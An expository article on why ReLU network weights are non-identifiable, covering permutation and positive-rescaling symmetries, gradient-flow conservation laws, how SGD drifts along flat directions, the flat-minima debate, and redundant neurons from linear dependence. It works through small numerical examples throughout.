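# Non-identifiability in ReLU networks: how redundant neurons create continuous families of equivalent weights

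## What does it mean that a ReLU network's weights cannot be identified?

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the formula reproduces a set of examples. The final weights determine the function the network computes from inputs to outputs, but different weights can produce the same function, so a person who knew the output for every possible input still could not tell which weights produced it. Statisticians call a parameter *non-identifiable* when even unlimited data leave more than one possible value for it.

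Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron. ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It satisfies σ(ct) = cσ(t) for every c ≥ 0, so doubling the input doubles the output. Because of this property, a ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent settings of its weights, whereas networks with older activation functions typically have only finitely many.

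### From weights to functions

A network with one hidden layer passes its input x to M neurons and adds up what they return:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Mσ(w_M·x + b_M) + c

M is the hidden width. Neuron m has incoming weights w_m, a bias b_m that shifts its kink, and an outgoing weight a_m that scales its contribution to the output. If x consists of p numbers, so does each w_m, and the network has M(p + 2) + 1 parameters in all. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyzes a simpler network without the biases and the constant c, which has M(p + 1) parameters.

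A network's weights can be written as a vector θ with one coordinate per weight. The *realization map* sends each θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. The *fiber* of θ is the set of all weight vectors for the same architecture that produce the same output as f_θ on every input.

Consider a neuron with no bias that takes a single number x and computes aσ(wx), and let the target be f(x) = 6σ(x). When w is positive, the neuron's output equals awσ(x), so it matches the target whenever aw = 6. These solutions form a fiber, a continuous curve that includes w = 1 with a = 6, w = 2 with a = 3, and w = ½ with a = 12. A negative w doesn't work, even if the product is 6. With w = −1 and a = −6, the neuron outputs 0 at x = 1, where the target is 6, and −6 at x = −1, where the target is 0.

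Two neurons compute a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x), and they leave more room:

| w₁ | a₁ | w₂ | a₂ | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6σ(x) + 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2σ(x) + 4σ(x) |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2σ(x) + 4σ(x) |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | −2 | 10σ(x) − 4σ(x) |

All four rows lie in the same fiber.

Under a strict definition, then, hardly any ReLU weights would be identifiable. Researchers therefore disregard two operations that leave the network's function unchanged. *Permutation* renumbers the neurons of a layer. *Positive rescaling* multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and divides its outgoing weights by c. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls weights *identifiable* when these two operations produce the whole fiber. The one-neuron weights (w, a) = (1, 6) are identifiable in this sense. The two-neuron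 weights in the table are not, because rescaling turns (1, 2, 1, 4) into (2, 1, 4, 1), but no combination of permutations and rescalings turns it into (1, 6, 0, 0). Identifiability therefore depends on the architecture, since the function 6σ(x) has identifiable weights at hidden width 1 but none at hidden width 2.

A *hidden symmetry* is a change of weights that preserves the network's function but is neither a permutation nor a positive rescaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives an example with a single neuron, σ(ax + b). Its output is zero for every x when (a, b) is either (0, 0) or (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one pair into the other.

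The extra freedom in the table comes from a *redundant neuron*, a neuron that can be removed without changing the function if the other weights are adjusted. In the row (1, 2, 1, 4), deleting the second neuron and raising a₁ from 2 to 6 leaves the function 6σ(x) unchanged. Weights are *minimal* if no network with fewer neurons in some layer, and no more in any other, computes the same function. None of the four rows in the table is minimal.

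The example is special because it has no biases and takes a single number as input. Every neuron therefore has its kink at x = 0, and two neurons with positive incoming weights always overlap. When biases can vary, two kinks coincide only by accident. Weights with none of the accidents on an agreed list are called *generic*. Gegenfurtner and colleagues define generic weights so that they form an open and dense set, which means that generic weights stay generic under any small enough change, and an arbitrarily small change can make any other weights generic.

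### Likelihood and posterior

Training data consist of n inputs x₁, …, x_n with observed outputs y₁, …, y_n. The *likelihood* of some weights is the probability, or probability density, that the network with those weights assigns to the observed outputs. If each observation equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance s², the logarithm of the likelihood is, up to a constant,

−[(y₁ − f_θ(x₁))² + … + (y_n − f_θ(x_n))²] / 2s²

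The weights enter this expression only through f_θ. Rügamer assumes the same of the likelihood in general, so two points in the same fiber have equal likelihood for any n.

Bayesian statistics adds a *prior*, a probability distribution over weights from before the data are in. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalizing gives the *posterior*, the distribution that takes the data into account. For two points θ and θ′ in the same fiber the likelihoods cancel:

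p(θ | data) / p(θ′ | data) = p(θ) / p(θ′)

The data can raise or lower the total probability of the fiber, but the relative probabilities of the weights within it stay the same as in the prior.

### Three kinds of sameness

Weights can agree in more than one sense, and many apparent disagreements about "flat" networks come from mixing the senses up.

The strongest form of equivalence is agreement on all inputs, which defines the fiber, and agreement on the training inputs alone is weaker. Suppose the training inputs are x = 1 and x = 2, with targets 6 and 12. The function 6σ(x) fits both perfectly, and so do the weights (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) = (1, 6, −1, −6), which compute 6σ(x) − 6σ(−x) = 6x. But at x = −1, 6σ(x) is 0 and 6x is −6, so adding that training input with target 0 would rule these weights out. Zhao and colleagues treat transformations that preserve outputs only on a given batch of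 data as a separate, data-dependent kind of symmetry. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which two networks that agree on a subset of the input space must have the same weights up to permutation and positive rescaling, and so must agree everywhere.

Agreement to first order is weaker still, and it concerns small changes around one setting of the weights. It is defined using the *Jacobian* J, the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. For a network with a single output, J has one row per training input and one column per weight. (The derivatives exist as long as no training input lands on a kink that affects the output.) Multiplying J by a small change of the weights gives the first-order change in the training outputs. The *kernel* of J is the set of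 weight changes for which this first-order change is zero.

For the single neuron aσ(wx) at w = 1, a = 6, with training inputs 1, 2 and −1, the rows of J are (6, 1), (12, 2) and (0, 0). A change (δw, δa) is in the kernel when 6δw + δa = 0, so the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −6). Moving by t(1, −6) gives w = 1 + t and a = 6 − 6t, with product 6 − 6t². At t = 0.1 the product is 5.94, while raising w alone by 0.1 would make it 6.6. The straight step leaves the fiber slowly because it follows the tangent to the curve aw = 6. A path along the curve itself stays in the fiber.

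Not every kernel direction corresponds to such an exact path. For example, a model with one weight u and output u² has derivative 2u. At u = 0 this derivative is zero, so J is zero and every change of u lies in its kernel. But any nonzero u changes the output. If the target is 0, the squared error is u⁴, which is only 0.0001 at u = 0.1, so it is easy to mistake the error for flat in a numerical test.

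A ReLU network's kernel can also contain both directions that leave the function exactly unchanged and directions that preserve it only to first order. At input x = 1, a neuron with input weight w and output weight a outputs aσ(w). At w = a = 0 both derivatives vanish, so the kernel is the entire plane. Changing a alone keeps the output at exactly zero, but raising both weights to u > 0 gives u². Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, report that for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights, the kernel contains the directions that shift weight between neurons without changing the function, as well as others that preserve it only to first order.

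A *likelihood-flat direction* is one along which the likelihood of the training data does not change. As before, we need to specify whether this holds exactly or to first order. Here "first order" has to refer to the network's outputs, because at a maximum the likelihood itself has zero slope in every direction, flat or not.

Where the derivatives exist, every smooth path within a fiber has its tangent in the kernel of the Jacobian. But a large kernel is not evidence of a large fiber. For a network with 1,000 weights, one output and 100 training examples, the Jacobian has only 100 rows, so its kernel has at least 900 dimensions, whatever function the network computes.

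A kernel direction that changes only the outgoing weights preserves the training outputs exactly, not just to first order, because the output is linear in those weights. The columns of J for the outgoing weights form the *activation matrix*, which contains the hidden neurons' outputs, with one row per training input and one column per neuron. For the last network in the table above, with inputs 1, 2 and −1, these columns are (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0), so raising a₁ by 2 and lowering a₂ by 1 leaves the training outputs unchanged.

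### Isolated solutions, continuous families and dimension

If ReLU is replaced by tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, a single neuron a tanh(wx) computes 6 tanh(x) only when (w, a) is (1, 6) or (−1, −6). These points are isolated, so any path between them passes through weights that give a different function. With ReLU, the weights of a neuron computing 6σ(x) can move continuously from (1, 6) to (2, 3) without changing the function.

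A continuous family of this sort is usually called a *manifold*, a set that looks like a piece of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space when seen closely enough around any of its points. Its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Isolated points have dimension 0, a circle has dimension 1, and the surface of a ball has dimension 2. The one-neuron solutions for 6σ(x) have dimension 1, since choosing w > 0 determines a. A whole fiber need not be a single manifold. It can consist of several pieces, which can differ in dimension.

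How far the size of a fiber varies can be seen in a network with seven weights from Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*. It has one input, two hidden neurons with biases and one output, and applies ReLU to the output as well:

σ(eσ(ax + b) + fσ(cx + d) + g)

If d is negative and the other six weights are positive, the function is flat at height g, then bends upward twice. Five numbers describe it: two bend points, two slopes and the height. The fiber near that point therefore has dimension 7 − 5 = 2. If instead a, b, d, e and g are negative and c and f are positive, the first neuron only pushes the output further below zero, where the last ReLU sets it to zero, so a, b and e can vary freely. Only two numbers, one bend point and one slope, now describe the function, so the fiber has dimension 7 − 2 = 5. Both cases are defined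 only by inequalities, so each fills a whole region of the weight space, and assuming generic weights does not rule out the larger fiber.

The numbers 5 and 2 are the *functional dimensions* at the two settings. Grigsby and colleagues define functional dimension as the greatest rank J can reach over finite sets of inputs. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses the term for a whole architecture and takes the maximum over its weights as well as inputs.

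### Why ReLU needed methods of its own

The first uniqueness theorems concerned sigmoid networks, which have S-shaped activation functions like tanh. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that the function of a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer determines its weights up to permutations and sign flips. *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks* (Kurková and Kainen, 1994) described which weights are equivalent in one-hidden-layer networks for a broad class of activation functions. Charles Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) showed that, under generic conditions, the function of a tanh network of any depth determines the number of layers, their widths and the weights, up to the same symmetries. Fefferman and Markel's *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* sketches the argument, which extends the network to complex inputs. There the output of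 a first-layer neuron becomes infinite at evenly spaced points, and the spacing gives the size of its incoming weight. The deeper layers can be worked out from how such points accumulate around one another. ReLU cannot be extended this way, because its values on one side of the kink do not determine its values on the other. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) proved uniqueness for specially constructed functions that come arbitrarily close to many bounded activation functions, but the theorem does not cover ReLU, which is unbounded. Work on ReLU starts from the kinks instead. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues recover weights layer by layer from the boundaries between regions where the function is linear, and *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses the missing derivative at zero to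 classify every symmetry of the one-hidden-layer case. Depth adds a further difficulty because, according to *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026), ReLU networks also have symmetries that span three or more layers, while all symmetries of tanh networks act within one pair of adjacent layers.

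## Which solutions do permutation and rescaling produce?

Permutation and positive rescaling apply to every ReLU network. For generic weights with one hidden layer, they produce the whole fiber, a result that Gegenfurtner and colleagues credit to a 2020 paper by Petzka and colleagues. With M neurons, permutation gives this fiber M! separate pieces, and rescaling gives each piece M dimensions.

### Permutation gives separate copies

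Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer does not change the network's output, because the next layer computes weighted sums over those neurons and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The same reordering applies to the rows of the layer's weight matrix, its biases, and the columns of the next weight matrix.

M neurons have M! = M × (M − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. For a layer of 16 neurons that makes

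16! = 20,922,789,888,000,

or about 21 trillion weight vectors for one function. Each layer has its own ordering, so three hidden layers of 16 neurons have (16!)³ ≈ 9.2 × 10³⁹. These counts assume that no two neurons in a layer have identical weights. Swapping identical neurons changes nothing, so k identical neurons divide the count by k!.

The copies are isolated. Swapping two neurons moves the weight vector by √2 times the distance between the two neurons' weights, so a small enough ball around any copy contains no other. Weights between two copies usually give a different function. For example, f(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Its neurons have (w, b, a) = (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, −1). Halfway along the straight line to the swapped copy, both neurons have weights (1, −½, 0), and the network outputs zero everywhere.

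Rescaling turns each permuted copy into a continuous family but does not join the families. For each neuron, it preserves the direction of the vector formed by the incoming weights and bias, and the product of that vector's length with the outgoing weight. Two permuted families coincide only if two neurons share both this direction and this product. Joining separate families requires something more, such as a surplus neuron.

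### Rescaling gives curves and sheets

For a single neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a, the property σ(ct) = cσ(t) gives, for any c > 0,

(a/c) σ(cw·x + cb) = (a/c) c σ(w·x + b) = a σ(w·x + b).

The bias has to scale by the same factor as the incoming weights, or the neuron's kink would move. Other activation functions allow similar rescaling. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats the general case σ(ct) = cᵖσ(t), in which the outgoing weight is divided by cᵖ instead of c.

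In a deep network, one neuron's outgoing weights are part of other neurons' incoming weights, so the factors combine. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, write this out weight by weight. Give each hidden neuron v a factor λ_v > 0, and give the inputs and outputs of the network the factor 1. Then change the weight from neuron u to neuron v, and the bias of v, as follows:

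w_uv → (λ_v / λ_u) w_uv and b_v → λ_v b_v.

Suppose each neuron u in one layer now returns λ_u times its old output. The weight from u to a neuron v in the next layer has been multiplied by λ_v/λ_u, so λ_u cancels and the total input to v, including the bias, is λ_v times what it was. Because λ_v is positive, ReLU preserves this factor, and v returns λ_v times its old output. The same argument applies to each layer in turn, from the inputs to the outputs. The factors are 1 at both ends, so the network computes the same function. The product of the weights along any path from input to output also stays the same, because each hidden neuron's λ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator.

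The one-neuron solutions for 6σ(x) form the curve aw = 6. Each active neuron in a larger network likewise adds one exactly flat dimension. A neuron is active if it fires on some input and has a nonzero outgoing weight. An active neuron's flat direction at the current weights is (w, b, −a). A network with one input, one output and three hidden layers of 16 active neurons has 593 weights and biases, and rescaling accounts for 48 flat dimensions.

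ReLU allows much less freedom here than having no activation function. Without one, any invertible matrix can mix the hidden neurons if the next layer applies its inverse, as Zhao and colleagues note. For 16 hidden neurons, this gives a 256-dimensional family of equivalent weights, compared with 16 dimensions from rescaling with ReLU.

### What gradient flow conserves

In the idealized case of infinitely small steps, training cannot move the weights along a rescaling curve, even though all points on the curve fit the data equally well.

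Let L be the training loss, the measure of misfit that training reduces. Rescaling does not change it, so L(cw, cb, a/c) = L(w, b, a) for every c > 0. Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

w·∂L/∂w + b ∂L/∂b = a·∂L/∂a.

The inner product of a neuron's incoming weights with their gradient equals the inner product of its outgoing weights with theirs. Equivalently, the gradient has no component along the flat direction (w, b, −a).

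*Gradient flow* is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps: every weight moves at a speed equal to minus its derivative. The squared length of the incoming weights then changes at the rate −2(w·∂L/∂w + b ∂L/∂b), and that of the outgoing weights at −2a·∂L/∂a. The two rates are equal, so the difference

D = |w|² + b² − |a|²

never changes. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) credits the conservation law for ReLU networks to a 2018 paper by Du and colleagues.

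Each neuron has one flat dimension and one conserved number, D, so the starting point alone determines which of the equivalent solutions gradient flow reaches. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c makes D increase steadily with c, from −∞ to ∞, so each value of D occurs exactly once on the curve of equivalent weights. If a neuron learning 6σ(x) starts at (w, a) = (1, 1), then D = 0 and gradient flow ends at (√6, √6), or about (2.45, 2.45). From (1, 2) it ends near (2.16, 2.77), and from (3, 1) near (3.35, 1.79). All three solutions compute the same function.

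Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, asked whether gradient flow conserves any other quantities regardless of the dataset. Their algorithm compares the number of independent conservation laws with the number already known, and it found no others for the ReLU architectures they tested. In networks with two hidden layers, Gegenfurtner and colleagues found continuous symmetries that have no corresponding conservation law.

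### What finite steps and noise change

Real training takes steps of size η, the learning rate, so the conservation law holds only approximately. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) gives the exact error for whole layers. Each step changes the difference of squared norms by η² times the difference of the squared gradient norms, because the terms proportional to η cancel by the identity above.

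For the single neuron with weights w and a, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product aw. The gradient is then (ag, wg), and one step turns w² − a² into

(w² − a²)(1 − η²g²).

When ηg is small, each step slightly shrinks the imbalance between the two weights. With the full training set, g goes to zero as the fit converges, so the shrinking stops and part of the initial imbalance remains.

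*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. If the data are noisy, g keeps fluctuating from batch to batch even at the best fit, and the imbalance keeps shrinking. In *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) derive the corresponding continuous-time law, in which |w² − a²| decays exponentially at a rate equal to the variance of g over single examples multiplied by η and divided by the batch size. A neuron that starts at (1, 6) therefore moves along the curve aw = 6 toward (√6, √6) without changing its function or the loss.

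The slide can be slow. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, the targets are 6σ(x) plus noise of variance 1, and training uses squared error, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 32. The neuron fits the data within a few dozen steps, but its imbalance takes roughly 100,000 steps to halve.

This drift comes entirely from the η² term, not from random motion along the curve. The identity between the inner products holds for every batch separately, so no batch gradient has a component along the curve. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the weights, by contrast, partly moves them along the curve. When Ziyin, Li and Ueda compared these methods on a product of two weights, the difference of squares stayed constant under full-batch gradient descent, went to zero under SGD, and diverged under gradient descent with added Gaussian noise.

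For a neuron with several incoming or outgoing weights, the drift stops where the gradient noise on the incoming weights has the same total variance as the noise on the outgoing weights. The norms of the two sets of weights generally aren't equal at that point. Ziyin, Li and Ueda trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons and 20 inputs and outputs on noisy data, and found that the noise terms balanced closely while the norms of the two layers became only approximately equal.

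Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the result to a broad class of continuous symmetries in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. As long as the noise does not vanish, each flat curve has exactly one balance point, possibly at infinity, and training moves toward it from either side, so in principle the final position on the curve no longer depends on the initial weights. Discrete full-batch gradient descent follows the same rule, but in their experience SGD reaches the balance point much more easily.

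The drift stops if a network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero and there is no gradient noise. The 2024 paper dismisses this case for large language models, which have more training text than they can fit exactly. But a wide ReLU network can easily fit a few hundred training points exactly, and its position on each curve may then still reflect its initialization.

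*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) explains the same effect as a change in the loss. To leading order, SGD with learning rate η behaves like gradient flow on the original loss plus an extra term, η/4 times the average squared norm of the batch gradient. For the single neuron, that squared norm is g²(w² + a²). The factor g² depends only on the product aw, so it is constant along the curve aw = 6, and the extra term is smallest where w = a. Rescaling changes the extra term but permutation does not, so SGD favors one point within each permuted piece and has no preference among the pieces. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shifts the balance toward equal norms.

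*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) gives a general test for when the extra term breaks a continuous symmetry. The test shows that the term breaks rescaling symmetry wherever the updates to a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights differ in length, which agrees with the calculation for one neuron.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang conclude that explanations of SGD based on conservation laws are questionable, because such laws hold only for an infinitesimal learning rate. They are right about where training ends if it runs long enough. Over a limited run, though, the difference can drift so slowly that treating it as conserved is still a good approximation, as in the 100,000-step example. In both cases, the training procedure determines which point on the curve is reached.

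### A flat direction is not a flat minimum

In machine learning, a "flat minimum" usually means a solution around which the loss rises slowly when the weights change a little. A long-standing conjecture holds that flat minima generalize better to new inputs than sharp ones. An exactly flat direction differs in that the loss stays constant along it indefinitely, however steeply the loss rises in other directions.

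A single training example with input 1 and target 6 shows the difference. The loss is ½(aw − 6)² for w > 0. At any solution, its matrix of second derivatives, the *Hessian*, is

| a²  6 |
| 6  w² |

and has eigenvalues 0 and a² + w². The zero belongs to the flat direction along the curve. The other eigenvalue is the curvature across the curve, which depends on the position along it:

| (w, a) | Conserved difference w² − a² | Curvature across the curve | Curvature for proportional changes |
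|---|---|---|---|
| (√6, √6) | 0 | 12 | 72 |
| (1, 6) | −35 | 37 | 72 |
| (0.1, 60) | −3,599.99 | 3,600.01 | 72 |

The last solution is 300 times as sharp as the first by the usual measure, but both compute 6σ(x), so they make the same predictions on every new input.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this into a general objection. They proved that, in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has rescaled copies whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large. Measuring the volume of the surrounding low-loss region instead doesn't help, because that volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers. In the example, the region where aw is within some small δ of 6 is a strip along the curve that gets thinner toward the ends but has infinite area.

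The objection rules out raw curvature as an explanation of generalization across all possible weights. Curvature may still be informative about the solutions training finds, since gradient flow and SGD don't reach arbitrary points on the rescaling curves. But when two trained networks differ in curvature, the difference can reflect how their weights are scaled as well as the functions they compute.

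Most proposed repairs change the measure so that rescaling cannot affect it. *ASAM* (2021) introduced *adaptive sharpness*, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. If w changes by a fraction ε₁ and a by a fraction ε₂, their product becomes 6(1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) everywhere on the curve aw = 6. The last column of the table shows the resulting curvature.

Another approach is to take the smallest value among equivalent weights, which would be 12 in the example. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) does this for a different redundancy, in which adding the same amount to every class score leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged.

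A third approach treats each set of equivalent weights as one point and measures curvature in the resulting *quotient space*. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) proves that for squared error and an exact fit, low curvature in that space limits how sensitive the network is to its inputs. Under further assumptions about the data, this limits the error on new examples. The paper also shows that if SGD is stable near a solution, in the sense that one step does not on average amplify small deviations, the sum of the curvatures there is at most twice the batch size divided by the learning rate. A network with 10 hidden neurons satisfied this bound in all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate tested, but the experiment did not test whether lower curvature goes with better generalization. Even with the symmetry removed, what counts as flat depends on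 how one chooses to measure distance in the quotient space.

The evidence that invariant measures predict generalization is mixed. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) computed adaptive sharpness for 56 image classifiers with the same transformer architecture, all trained on ImageNet. The correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. In several other comparisons, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data. They concluded that sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate more than it tracked generalization.

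In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got better results by pairing sharpness with a measure of complexity. They counted how often a network that was lower on both measures had the larger gap between test and training loss. Suitable pairs did well across many architectures and training methods, though not all. The size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness mattered more than the choice of curvature statistic, and larger perturbations often worked much better than infinitesimal ones. The plain norm of the weights, which rescaling changes, was still useful for networks trained by SGD with weight decay. Complexity measures based on the network's outputs were more robust than those based on its weights.

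Invariance to rescaling also covers only one source of redundancy. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that existing sharpness measures fail for transformers because attention has much richer symmetries, and they define sharpness on a quotient space that removes those symmetries too.

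## When does linear dependence between hidden neurons add more solutions?

When the hidden neurons' outputs are linearly dependent, the neurons' individual contributions to the network's output can change while their sum stays the same. This adds solutions beyond those from permutation and rescaling, which leave each neuron's contribution unchanged.

Write h_m(x) = σ(w_m·x + b_m) for the output of neuron m in a network with one hidden layer. Suppose that some numbers k₁, …, k_M and k₀, not all zero, satisfy

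k₁h₁(x) + … + k_M h_M(x) + k₀ = 0 for every input x.

Adding t times the left-hand side to the network's output adds zero, so for every t

f(x) = (a₁ + tk₁)h₁(x) + … + (a_M + tk_M)h_M(x) + (c + tk₀).

The outgoing weights and the output bias c can therefore move along an infinite straight line without changing f. This direction is exactly flat, not just to first order, whatever values the outgoing weights have. In a network with several outputs, each output has its own outgoing weights and bias, so a single relation gives one flat direction per output, or ten for a classifier with ten classes.

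A relation also makes a neuron redundant. If k₁ is not zero, choosing t = −a₁/k₁ makes the first neuron's outgoing weight zero, and deleting that neuron then does not change the network's output.

### Copies, constants and disconnected neurons

The simplest relation holds between two *copies*, neurons whose incoming weights and biases are the same up to a shared positive factor. For example, σ(3x − 3) is always three times σ(x − 1). If σ(3x − 3) has outgoing weight 1 and σ(x − 1) has outgoing weight 5, the two neurons together compute 8σ(x − 1). Outgoing weights of 2 and 2, or 0 and 8, give the same function. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu give the general rule in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*. If the second neuron returns λ times the output of the first, then lowering the first outgoing weight by z and raising the second by z/λ leaves the function unchanged.

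Moving all the outgoing weight to one copy and deleting the other *merges* the two neurons. The reverse step, *splitting*, replaces one neuron with several copies whose contributions add up to the original. Kobialka and colleagues give each copy a share ρ of the original, with the shares adding up to 1, by multiplying all the original weights by √ρ. Each copy's contribution is then √ρ × √ρ = ρ times the original. For example, splitting the neuron (w, a) = (√6, √6) into shares of ¼ and ¾ gives copies that contribute 1.5σ(x) and 4.5σ(x). The squared weights still add up to 12, so a penalty on squared weights is the same for both solutions.

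A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero outputs the same value for every input. If its bias is 2, that value is 2, so raising its outgoing weight by 1 and lowering the output bias by 2 doesn't change the network's output. The neuron's own bias can also change, as long as the output bias changes to compensate. If the neuron's bias is negative, the neuron always outputs zero, and its outgoing weight can take any value.

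The last of these cases does not require any relation between the neurons' outputs. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values without changing the network's output.

These cases differ in how much freedom they give. Take a network with p inputs, one output and identifiable weights, and add one neuron without changing the function:

| The added neuron | What can vary | Dimensions added to the fiber |
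|---|---|---|
| has outgoing weight zero | its incoming weights and bias | p + 1 |
| copies another neuron | its scale and its outgoing weight | 2 |
| is constant | its bias and its outgoing weight | 2 |

With one input, all three add two dimensions. With 100 inputs, a disconnected neuron adds 101 dimensions and a copy still adds only two.

Ramakrishnan points out that these three cases also occur in one-hidden-layer networks with almost any other activation function, except that copies then generally need identical incoming weights instead of proportional ones.

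### The two-neuron surface

The two-neuron networks for 6σ(x), without biases, show how rescaling and copying combine. If w₁ and w₂ are both positive, the network computes the target exactly when

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = 6.

This is one equation in four unknowns, and its solutions form a three-dimensional surface. We can choose any positive w₁ and w₂ and any a₁, and then a₂ must be (6 − w₁a₁)/w₂.

Let s = w₁a₁ be the first neuron's share of the slope, which leaves 6 − s for the second. Rescaling the two neurons changes w₁ and w₂ but not s, so it accounts for two of the three dimensions. The third comes from shifting slope from one neuron to the other, and s can be any real number. Of the earlier solutions (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂), (1, 2, 1, 4) and (2, 1, 4, 1) both have s = 2, while (1, 10, 2, −2) has s = 10.

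The surface is not the whole fiber. If w₂ is negative, the second neuron fires only on negative inputs, where the target is zero. Its outgoing weight then has to be zero, and the first neuron has to supply the full slope with w₁a₁ = 6. Only w₁ and w₂ remain free, so these solutions form a two-dimensional sheet. The sheet meets the edge of the surface where w₂ = a₂ = 0, for example at (1, 6, 0, 0). (With biases, b₂ would be free as well, and the sheet would also have three dimensions.)

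Gradient flow from a given starting point reaches only one point on the surface. As long as both incoming weights stay positive, it conserves w₁² − a₁², w₂² − a₂² and w₁w₂ − a₁a₂. Suppose the outgoing weights start at zero and the incoming weights at 2 and 1. The flow then ends near (2.68, 1.79, 1.34, 0.89), where the first neuron supplies 4.8 of the slope and the second 1.2. This 4 to 1 ratio equals the ratio of the squared initial incoming weights. The third conservation law is consistent with the search by Marcotte and colleagues, which found no such additional laws, because they looked for quantities conserved throughout the weight space. Gegenfurtner and colleagues looked for quantities conserved only in parts of it, and proved a law of the same form for neurons that never switch off in deeper networks.

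### Opposite neurons

Two neurons are *opposite* if the incoming weights and bias of one are a negative multiple of the other's. They share a kink but fire on different sides of it. Up to rescaling, their outputs are σ(u) and σ(−u) for some linear function u = w·x + b, and

σ(u) − σ(−u) = u.

The identity ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u holds for every u. For u = 3 the left side is 3 − 0, and for u = −3 it is 0 − 3. Two neurons that receive u and −u before the ReLU can therefore produce a linear function with no kink.

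The outputs of a single pair satisfy no linear relation, even together with the constant 1, as long as u itself varies. The pair may still have extra solutions, depending on its outgoing weights. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, compare two functions of one input. The absolute value |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) has identifiable weights in a two-neuron network. The function x = σ(x) − σ(−x) does not, because

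x = σ(x − t) − σ(t − x) + t

for every t. The kink of |x| at zero fixes the position of both neurons. In the formula for x, the two kinks cancel wherever they are, so the pair can slide along the line while the output bias compensates. Neither neuron is redundant here, because a single ReLU neuron is constant on one side of its kink and cannot compute x by itself. So even a one-hidden-layer network can have a continuous family beyond rescaling without a surplus neuron, but only if its weights satisfy this special coincidence.

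With two opposite pairs on a line, a linear relation appears. The functions x and x − 1 differ by 1, so writing each as a pair of neurons gives

σ(x) − σ(−x) − σ(x − 1) + σ(1 − x) = 1 for every x.

At x = ½ the four terms are ½, 0, 0 and ½, and at x = 2 they are 2, 0, −1 and 0. They sum to 1 for every x, so the network's output stays the same if the outgoing weights of the four neurons change by t, −t, −t and t and the output bias changes by −t. Any one of the four neurons is therefore redundant, even though no two are copies.

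By this identity, the ramp σ(x) − σ(x − 1) from the permutation example also equals σ(−x) − σ(1 − x) + 1. In a network with all four neurons, the outgoing weights and the output bias can move continuously from one formula to the other:

| Outgoing weight of σ(x) | of σ(−x) | of σ(x − 1) | of σ(1 − x) | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

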